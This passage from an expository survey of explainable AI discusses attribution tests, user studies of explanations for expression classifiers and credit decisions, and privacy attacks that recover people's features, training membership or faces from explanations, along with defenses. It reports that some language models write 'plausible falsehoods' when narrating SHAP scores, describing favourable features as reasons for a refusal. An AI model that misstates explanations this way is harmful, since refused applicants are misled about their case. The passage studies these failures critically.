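AGOP-IxG came last on income and third on credit card default. The two methods that did best on income did worst on default. The differences are small. On income, the best and worst areas correspond to average accuracies of 78.8 and 80.1 per cent. Katakam concludes that all five methods find comparably important columns. That may be right, but a random ranking would have shown how much better than chance they were. He also notes that ROAR tests an average ranking, whereas AGOP-IxG is meant to explain single cases. So the real data neither confirm nor refute its lead on the artificial tables.

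### What a passed test licenses

Passing a test supports a claim only about the kind of change the test made. If a map changes when the model's weights are randomized, a developer can conclude that the map isn't merely a filtered copy of the photograph, but a map of random noise can also pass this test. If replacing the three highest-ranked columns in a lender's data lowers the score more than replacing three random ones, the lender can say that the model depends on those columns, relative to the replacement values. The lender can't yet say that they are the main reasons for a refusal, because replacing another set might lower the score more.

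Sarpong and Commey note that randomisation results vary with the model, data and software settings, so a lender can't rely on a test that someone else ran on photographs. A good average score also doesn't guarantee that the explanation for one applicant is accurate. And someone can alter a model or an input so that the attributions mislead while the predictions barely change.

For a single important case, testing the specific attribution is often better than looking for a method with a good record. If a map highlights the eyebrows in a photograph that an expression classifier labelled "angry", the developer can edit the eyebrows in several realistic ways and run the classifier again. If the label changes each time and similar edits elsewhere do not change it, there is good evidence that the eyebrows mattered for that photograph, whichever method highlighted them.

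## Do attributions help the people who read them?

An attribution can describe a model accurately without helping the person who reads it. User studies often mix three outcomes that could count as help. People may like an explanation, meaning that they find it clear or say it makes them trust the model. They may become better at predicting what the model will do. Or they may become better at telling when the model is right, so that they follow it only when they should.

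An explanation that helps people predict a model's decisions may not help them judge whether those decisions are right. Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone under 25. A loan officer who knows this can predict its decision on each of these applicants, but she can't tell which of them would have repaid. Another officer may find a bar chart of attributions clear and reassuring without getting better at predicting the model's decisions or judging who would repay.

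Researchers can observe trust instead of asking about it. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants judged each loan application on their own, then saw an AI system's advice and decided again. Researchers can compare the two decisions to see whether the advice changed anyone's mind and, if they know the true outcome, whether the change was correct.

### Guessing what an expression classifier will answer

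Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition*, measured all three outcomes in an online experiment with 280 people in seven groups of 40. They trained a convolutional network on the posed faces of CK+. One group saw no explanations. Three groups saw pictures in which LIME, SHAP or a saliency map highlighted regions of the face. The other three saw facial action units, the coded muscle movements described earlier, as words ("nose wrinkled"), as outlines drawn on the face, or as both.

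Participants first studied 14 photographs, with one correct and one incorrect classification for each of seven expressions. They saw the true label, the network's label and their group's type of explanation. The test used 28 unposed photographs, four per expression, and the network had misclassified half of them. Nahulanthran and colleagues chose that proportion because the best classifiers get only about 52 per cent of this dataset right. Participants no longer saw the network's label and had to say which emotion the face showed and which the network would predict.

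The second answer measures prediction directly. To measure trust, the researchers compared the two answers. They counted trust as appropriate if a person gave the same answer twice when the network was right about a photograph, or two different answers when it was wrong. Someone who always gave the same answer twice would score 50 per cent, and so would someone who always gave two different answers.

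| Explanation | Predicting the network's label, compared with no explanation | Appropriate trust, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, SHAP or saliency map | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| Action units, picture only | No significant gain | Better |
| Action units, words only | Better | Better |
| Action units, words and picture | Better | Better |

The F statistic compares variation between groups with variation within them. For prediction, comparing the four kinds of picture and the control group gave F(4,195) = 2.21, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 7 per cent of the time (p = 0.07). Comparing the three action-unit formats and the control group gave F(3,156) = 15.41 (p < 0.001). The action-unit picture also did better on appropriate trust than LIME, SHAP and saliency maps.

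The groups didn't differ significantly in their reported trust in the network or satisfaction with the explanations, so a study that used only questionnaires would have missed the effects in the table. Nahulanthran and colleagues say that words and pictures together improve understanding more than either does alone. But the differences they report show only that the combination did better than pictures alone, so the improvement may come entirely from the words.

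The trust score ignores whether either of the participant's answers is correct. Suppose the network labels a neutral face "sad". A participant who also thinks the face is sad, and expects the network to agree, has predicted its output correctly but gets no credit for appropriate trust. A participant who answers "angry" for the face and "fear" for the network gets the credit, although both answers are wrong.

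### Do the action units explain the classifier?

Unsurprisingly, words helped people guess the label. The phrase "lip corners pulled up" nearly reveals it, whereas a map that highlights the mouth doesn't show whether the network detected a smile or a grimace.

But the action units come from a second network, which Nahulanthran and colleagues trained to predict 15 units from the classifier's last convolutional features and its eight emotion scores. The classifier doesn't use these units to choose an expression, so the second network can predict a movement that had no influence on the classification. It also learned from posed faces, in which certain movements nearly always accompany certain expressions. It could therefore predict "nose wrinkled" from a high score for disgust, even if the nose in the photograph is smooth. In that case, the words would indirectly give participants the label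 they had to guess.

This might also explain the improvement in trust. A reader who sees a smooth nose beside the words "nose wrinkled" may reasonably suspect a mistake. That warning is useful, but it doesn't make the explanation faithful. Testing an additional group that saw action units from software with no access to the classifier would show how much of the benefit came from describing the face. Testing another group that saw only the emotion scores would show how much came from leaking the label.

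The study is also too small to establish that the standard methods are useless. Nahulanthran and colleagues chose the sample to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a medium effect, f = 0.25, where f is the spread of the group averages divided by the spread within groups. If one method worked and the other four groups scored the same, an effect of that size would mean a gain of about 0.6 standard deviations. The experiment would miss such a gain one time in five, and smaller gains more often. The observed F of 2.21 corresponds to an f of about 0.21, although chance would produce some spread even among identical groups. The experiment would very probably have detected a benefit as large as the one from words, where f was about 0.54.

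The participants were English-speaking laypeople with nothing at stake, and all judged the same 28 photographs. A clinician who works with one classifier for months might learn to interpret its attribution maps.

### What data-protection experts found missing

In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues asked legal experts to assess credit explanations against the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. They approached around thirty academics and practitioners who work on AI and law. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews.

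The experts took the role of a bank's legal adviser. The bank's random forest had refused two loan applications, one correctly and one wrongly. All nine experts saw a SHAP chart for the whole model. Each also saw two of three explanations of the individual decision: a SHAP chart, a table from DiCE, and rules from LORE. DiCE lists similar applications that the model would have approved. LORE gives a rule that led to the decision and another that would have reversed it.

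The experts found the whole-model chart the least helpful, and one of them could not see how to build a coherent argument for someone's creditworthiness from it. They wanted to see the customer's own values, the factors that applied to her case, the final percentage for being high-risk and the data used to train the model.

The experts' comments on the SHAP chart for the single decision ranged from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me", and some wanted plain text instead of a plot. They split evenly on whether a customer could use the chart to contest the refusal, while a small majority thought DiCE was suitable for this. But they mostly considered both methods inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair.

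Better charts would not be enough to check for discrimination, which requires comparing many applicants. The missing customer details are much easier to supply.

State and colleagues do not claim that their nine selected experts represent the profession, and only four of the nine saw LORE. The experts also judged what an average bank customer would understand, but no customers took part. The study collected informed opinions about whether the explanations are fit for legal use and did not measure what a refused applicant learns from them.

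### Turning scores into sentences

Language models can turn attribution scores into the plain text that some of the experts wanted. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) cite earlier findings that lay readers prefer these narratives to the scores themselves. They examine whether the narratives report the scores correctly and whether they are equally accurate for different social groups.

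Van den Bulck and colleagues trained random forests on four datasets: German loan applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese school students and US law students. The forests did not use protected characteristics such as sex, age or race. From each dataset, the researchers took 100 people with an unfavourable prediction and gave five language models each person's details and three largest SHAP values. The table shows how often the models' narratives gave the right direction and rank for a feature's influence.

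| Language model | Direction, German loans | Direction, all datasets | Rank, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 81.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

In most errors of direction, the language model presented a favourable feature as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these statements plausible falsehoods. In the German data, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, but GPT-4o mini always described it as a disadvantage. An applicant who believed this might open an account to improve her chances. The two smallest language models misdescribed more than half of the favourable features in this way, compared with 3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

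Such errors can affect groups unequally even when the language model treats everyone alike. GPT-4o mini always ranked the checking account first for loan applicants, whatever its SHAP value. The checking account was the top feature by SHAP value for 57 per cent of the men and 38 per cent of the women. The narratives named the right top feature for 90 per cent of the men and 65 per cent of the women.

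Other differences came from the protected characteristic. Van den Bulck and colleagues generated each narrative with the characteristics disclosed, withheld, or swapped for another value. When the prompt disclosed race, Claude Sonnet 4.6's narratives for 38 per cent of non-white law applicants and 12 per cent of white ones included a statement that race or gender had played no part in the decision. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white reduced their figure to 10 per cent. The statements were true, but they used up part of the 250-word limit. Narratives for non-white applicants covered 15 per cent of the features outside the top three when the prompt disclosed race, and 28 per cent when it didn't.

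GPT-4.1 also wrote less positively to boys than to girls about their predicted school failure, with average tone scores of 0.37 for boys and 0.44 for girls on a scale from −1 to 1. Relabelling the girls as boys removed the gap.

Withholding the protected characteristics mostly removed the differences in coverage and tone, but not those that came from plausible falsehoods. It could also introduce errors. In the employment data, GPT-4o mini stated women's feature values correctly 84 per cent of the time when their characteristics were hidden and 96 per cent when they were visible. Only the two most accurate language models showed no significant differences between groups when the characteristics were withheld. With 100 people per dataset, the study could have missed smaller differences.

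Nobody read the narratives as an applicant would, so the study doesn't show how the errors affect understanding or the decision to appeal. But if readers prefer fluent text and can't see the SHAP values, they have little chance of noticing a plausible error. Before sending a narrative, a lender can automatically check the direction and rank stated in each sentence against the scores.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

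Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested this with 37 analysts, including professional fraud reviewers, who made 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets on topics such as credit, maternal health and financial fraud. Analysts either saw a model's score with a bar chart of Shapley values and short written reasons, or worked without an explanation. The researchers kept the layout the same and varied the value function, which is the rule for handling absent features.

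The table gives odds ratios for six of the eight versions. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means the same odds as with no explanation. For clarity, it means the same odds as with the average explanation.

| Value function | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single baseline, zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Single baseline, averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
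| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal, each column drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |

No version significantly changed accuracy, but the average baseline, the conditional rule and the counterfactual rule substantially raised confidence. The counterfactual rule compares a case with altered copies that would get a different decision. The analysts found the fourth version in the table clearest, but it did not significantly increase confidence.

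Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, several of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, see a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when it is wrong. Higher confidence with no gain in accuracy is a reason for concern, but direct evidence of automation bias would require showing that explanations made analysts agree more often with the model's mistakes.

The accuracy estimates are also imprecise. For the version with the highest odds ratio, 1.19, the standard error implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7. If analysts were right 70 per cent of the time without explanations, that interval would put their accuracy with explanations between 65 and 80 per cent.

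The study also found that measures such as sparsity and deletion scores did not predict which explanations analysts would find clear, so they are a poor substitute for asking readers. This finding does not count against using deletion tests to measure faithfulness, since an accurate explanation of a complicated model may well be hard to read.

A field experiment at a large Asian microloan company had a more encouraging result. *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025) varied how much information human evaluators received, whether they worked with the machine, and whether they saw explanations of its decisions. With only explanations or only extensive information, the evaluators did not improve on the machine's performance. With both, they achieved a significantly lower default rate than the machine alone. Gender gaps also shrank.

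This is stronger evidence of practical value than a questionnaire or a laboratory task, because the study measured whether real borrowers defaulted. It is consistent with the analysts' results, since explanations alone didn't help here either. According to the researchers, the combination prompted evaluators to think again and connect newly noticed features with overlooked ones that could correct the machine's mistakes. A lender who gives reviewers only a score and a list of attributions should therefore not expect the same benefit.

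## What do published attributions reveal about people?

An attribution list can reveal much more about a person than the prediction it explains. In the linear loan model, many applicants can have log-odds of −1.3, but only one set of inputs produces the refused applicant's contributions of +0.4, −1.8 and −0.4. Anyone who knows the coefficients can use these contributions to calculate her income, debt ratio and years employed.

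Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations to breach privacy or model secrecy. One study proves that exact Shapley values for a linear regression always allow a person's features to be reconstructed. Another estimated people's features from Shapley values produced with tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Its attack recovered the features that mattered most to the model more reliably than the others, and neural networks were generally the most vulnerable models. Both results hold even if the person's record was not in the training data.

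In a linear model, plain gradients reveal less about people. The gradient of the log-odds is the same for every applicant, so it reveals the lender's formula but nothing about the individual. The gradient of the loss also reveals the applicant's approval probability p, through the factor p − y. In a neural network, the gradient of the log-odds varies from person to person.

### Was this person in the training data?

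Attributions also depend on what the model learned, so they can reveal something about the people whose records were used to train it. In membership inference, someone works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on diabetic patients, finding that a person's record was included reveals that they have diabetes.

Training lowers a model's loss on the records it is trained on. When the model fits one of them very closely, the loss-gradient there is usually small, as it was for the applicant with log-odds of 5. A small gradient is only weak evidence that a record was in the training data, because the model also makes confident predictions on easy cases it wasn't trained on. The evidence is stronger when the model is much more confident about its training records than about similar new ones, which is a sign of overfitting.

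Shokri and colleagues tested whether a model's training records can be identified from the gradients of its output, which tend to be small where the model is confident. They took equal numbers of training records and new ones, so guessing would be right half the time, and classified a record as a training record if its gradients varied little across features.

| Dataset | Features | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Did gradients reveal membership? |
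|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping histories) | 600 | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | No |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | No |
| Hospital (diabetic patients) | 127 | 64% | 61% | No |
| Adult (census incomes) | 14 | 85% | 85% | No |

The last two models had hardly overfitted, so there was little to detect. The photograph models had overfitted badly, but the spread of the slopes varied so much between photographs that it was a poor guide to membership. In experiments with artificial data, the size of the gradient was almost unrelated to membership with up to about 100 features, and a link appeared at around 1,000 to 10,000 features. A loan table with 20 or 30 columns is well below that range.

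Integrated Gradients revealed about as much as the plain gradient, and layer-wise relevance propagation revealed about as much or somewhat less. Attacks using SmoothGrad or LIME never did better than guessing. The evidence on LIME is thin because it is slow to compute, so Shokri and colleagues tested it only on models trained on 1,000 records. In that smaller test, the attack using the plain gradient also failed on the shopping data. They conjecture that methods based on altered inputs resist the attack because they query the model on unfamiliar inputs, where its behaviour is unspecified. They add that this resistance may be a flaw, since a good explanation of a model that has memorised its training data should reflect the memorising.

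Combining the explanation with the prediction or the loss worked no better than using the best of them alone. Shokri and colleagues detected no benefit from the explanation when the attacker knew the loss. The explanation would therefore matter most when a service publishes only a label alongside it.

### Stronger attacks on image classifiers

An attack can cause a serious leak even if its average accuracy is low. For example, an attack that identifies 1 per cent of the training records with near certainty and guesses at the rest is right only slightly more than half the time. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) therefore examines whether an attacker can confidently identify particular training records with few false alarms.

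A 2024 study described by Oksuz and colleagues used explanations to identify which CIFAR-100 photographs a classifier had been trained on. The researchers altered the pixels that an explanation ranked highest or lowest and recorded how the classifier's confidence fell. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, they identified 2.2 to 3.7 per cent of the training photographs. Among 10,000 training photographs and 10,000 others, that means 220 to 370 correct identifications and about 10 false ones. The seven explanation methods they used included SmoothGrad and LIME, so the earlier conjecture that such methods are safe looks doubtful. However, a version of the attack that used no explanations also did much better than older attacks, so the explanations account for only part of the improvement.

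For facial-expression classifiers, the more obvious risk is to the person in the photograph. *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (2021) uses an emotion classifier as its running example and tries to reconstruct the face from the classifier's output well enough to identify the person. Seven class probabilities contain little information about what someone looks like, but a 100-by-100-pixel saliency map contains 10,000 numbers arranged in the shape of the face. According to Oksuz and colleagues, reconstructions that used the map were better than those that used the prediction alone, and maps for several classes at once increased the risk further. The attack could also improve when the classifier published no map, because the researchers estimated one from the prediction.

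Oksuz and colleagues caution that similarity scores measure this risk imperfectly, because a reconstruction can score well by reproducing the background, and a poor likeness may still be recognisable.

The maps that are least useful as explanations may be among the most revealing about people. A map from guided backpropagation, which failed the randomisation test, explains very little about the classifier but can still show the outline of a person's face.

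### Race and sex

Duddu and Boutet asked whether attributions reveal a person's race or sex. They trained neural networks on four tables covering census incomes, criminal defendants (COMPAS), law students and credit card customers. They computed attributions with Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP and SmoothGrad. They then trained a second model to infer race and sex from the attributions, using people whose race and sex they knew, and tested it on other people.

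Duddu and Boutet tested how well race and sex can be inferred from a network's attributions. When race and sex were inputs of the network, the mean F1 scores were 0.92 for race and 0.88 for sex. Without those inputs, the scores were 0.83 and 0.77. They conclude that leaving out sensitive features does not protect them, and that attributions reveal more than predictions do.

When race and sex are inputs to the model, their own attributions can reveal them. Suppose a model adds 0.2 to the log-odds of every man, and half of the people are men. Relative to the average person, sex contributes +0.1 for each man and −0.1 for each woman, so the sign of that attribution reveals the person's sex. The scores of 0.92 and 0.88 are also higher than the averages of about 0.85 and 0.79 from predictions alone.

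The other result is much weaker. The table below compares F1 scores for networks that did not receive race or sex. The attribution scores are averages over the four methods, and the prediction scores come from an earlier study that Duddu and Boutet say used the same set-up.

| Dataset | Race, from attributions | Race, from predictions | Sex, from attributions | Sex, from predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
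| Census incomes | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| COMPAS | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Law students | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Credit cards | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Mean | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

On average, the attributions revealed no more than the predictions. They revealed more on the census data and less on the law and credit data.

F1 scores can also be high even if an attack is no better than always guessing the larger group. If 60 per cent of people belong to one group, always guessing that group finds all its members and is right 60 per cent of the time, which gives an F1 score of 0.75. In the credit data, the attack on sex came close to this, finding about 90 per cent of the larger group and being right about 60 per cent of the time. The scores for sex in the COMPAS and law data mostly fit the same pattern. The census result is more convincing, because about 80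 per cent of the attack's guesses of "man" were right, while only about two-thirds of the people are men.

The race score for the credit data is hard to interpret. In *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025) adapted Duddu and Boutet's preparation of the data, but they list its sensitive features as sex and age, not race.

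### Does the information come from the model?

Duddu and Boutet argue that the other features do not already reveal race and sex, because their linear correlations with those attributes are close to zero. They conclude that the attack must exploit something the network memorised. Allana and colleagues use the same argument.

Low correlation doesn't establish this. Suppose a table has two yes-or-no columns, all four combinations are equally common, and a person is a woman exactly when the two answers differ. Neither column correlates with sex, but together they reveal it perfectly. In Duddu and Boutet's results, the attributions for race and sex also had correlations near zero with race and sex themselves, yet the attack inferred both from those attributions with high F1 scores on the census data.

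When race and sex are not inputs, Duddu and Boutet assume that the attacker can choose what to submit to the network. The attributions are then computed only from features the attacker already has and a network that never received race or sex. For someone outside the training data, the attributions can't contain more information about race than those features do, although they may make that information easier to extract. They create a new risk only if someone sees them without the features.

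A fair test would compare attack models of the same kind trained separately on the other features, the prediction, the attributions, and the prediction and attributions together. Oksuz and colleagues recommend the central part of this comparison, which is to change only the explanation while keeping the attacker's other knowledge fixed. They also call for comparisons with group sizes and proxy features. If adding the attributions to the prediction improved the guesses, publishing them would create a risk for people whose records are otherwise private. If the other features alone worked just as well, an attacker who already had the record would gain nothing from the attributions.

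### What protects an explanation?

Allana and colleagues tried three defenses against Duddu and Boutet's attack. They trained networks on artificial records that imitated the real ones, trained networks with differential privacy, or added random noise to the finished attributions. Differential privacy limits how much any single training record can affect the result. With a privacy budget of ε, adding or removing one record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely (about 2.7 times for ε = 1), apart from a very small allowance.

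The experiments used Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, SHAP and LIME on four tabular datasets, including the credit data. The figures below show the change in the share of attack attempts that succeeded.

| Protection | Attacks that became less successful | Largest fall | Largest rise | Effect on the network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial training records | 48% | 9% | 27% | Down by up to 12 points |
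| Differentially private training | 44% | 37% | 18% | Down by up to 37 points |
| Noise on the attributions | 93% | 49% | Under 4% | None |

Only noise consistently reduced the attack's success. The largest fall, 49.47 per cent, was for sex in the census data with Integrated Gradients. In the credit data, the largest fall for each method and feature was only 2 to 19 per cent, because the attack was already little better than guessing.

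Differentially private training protects the people in the training data, whereas this attack targets the person whose prediction the attributions explain, which helps explain why the defense failed. Oksuz and colleagues stress this distinction and note that an explanation computed only from a differentially private model keeps the privacy guarantee for the model's training records. In the 2024 study of photographs, this kind of training reduced membership inference but could substantially damage both the classifier and its explanations.

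Noise can distort explanations in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. Allana and colleagues report that three measures of explanation quality mostly stayed stable, and conclude that noise did not harm the explanations. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with noise strong enough to hide a person's sex in her attributions. Suppose a lender adds independent Laplace noise, with an average size of one point, to each of the refused applicant's scores. Her debt truly contributes −1.8 and her short work history −0.4, but her work history would appear more damaging than her debt about one time in five. Measures that miss such a change are too insensitive to show whether noise harms explanations. Anyone who obtains several noisy versions of the same explanation can also remove much of the noise by averaging them.

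More targeted changes may sacrifice less usefulness. Oksuz and colleagues report that *DeepLeak*, which tested 15 explanation methods on images, reduced membership leakage by 46.5 to 95 per cent by clipping, masking or adding calibrated noise to the scores. The average loss of usefulness was at most 3.3 per cent. An explanation's sensitivity and sparsity predicted leakage better than the choice of method did. These results concern training records, so they don't establish that the same changes would protect the person whose prediction is being explained.

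### The duty to explain and the duty to protect

Shokri and colleagues are optimistic that some methods can explain a model without exposing people's data, but they expect these methods to give worse explanations. For lenders, this is partly a legal problem, because a US notice refusing credit must state the reasons accurately, and noise added to protect data can change which reason comes first.

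The conflict is milder when only the applicant reads the explanation, because she already knows her own debts. The danger is that other people may obtain it through a shared screenshot, an intercepted message or a stolen file. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend treating explanation reports as sensitive data by restricting access, encrypting them and limiting how long anyone keeps them. These measures do not change the scores, whereas adding noise does.

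A lender can also send a notice that names the reasons without scores, which reveals much less than a full list of attributions. But the applicant then has less information to check whether the stated reason was the main one. Giving her the short reasons and an auditor the full scores would limit the exposure, although she would have to rely on the auditor to check them.
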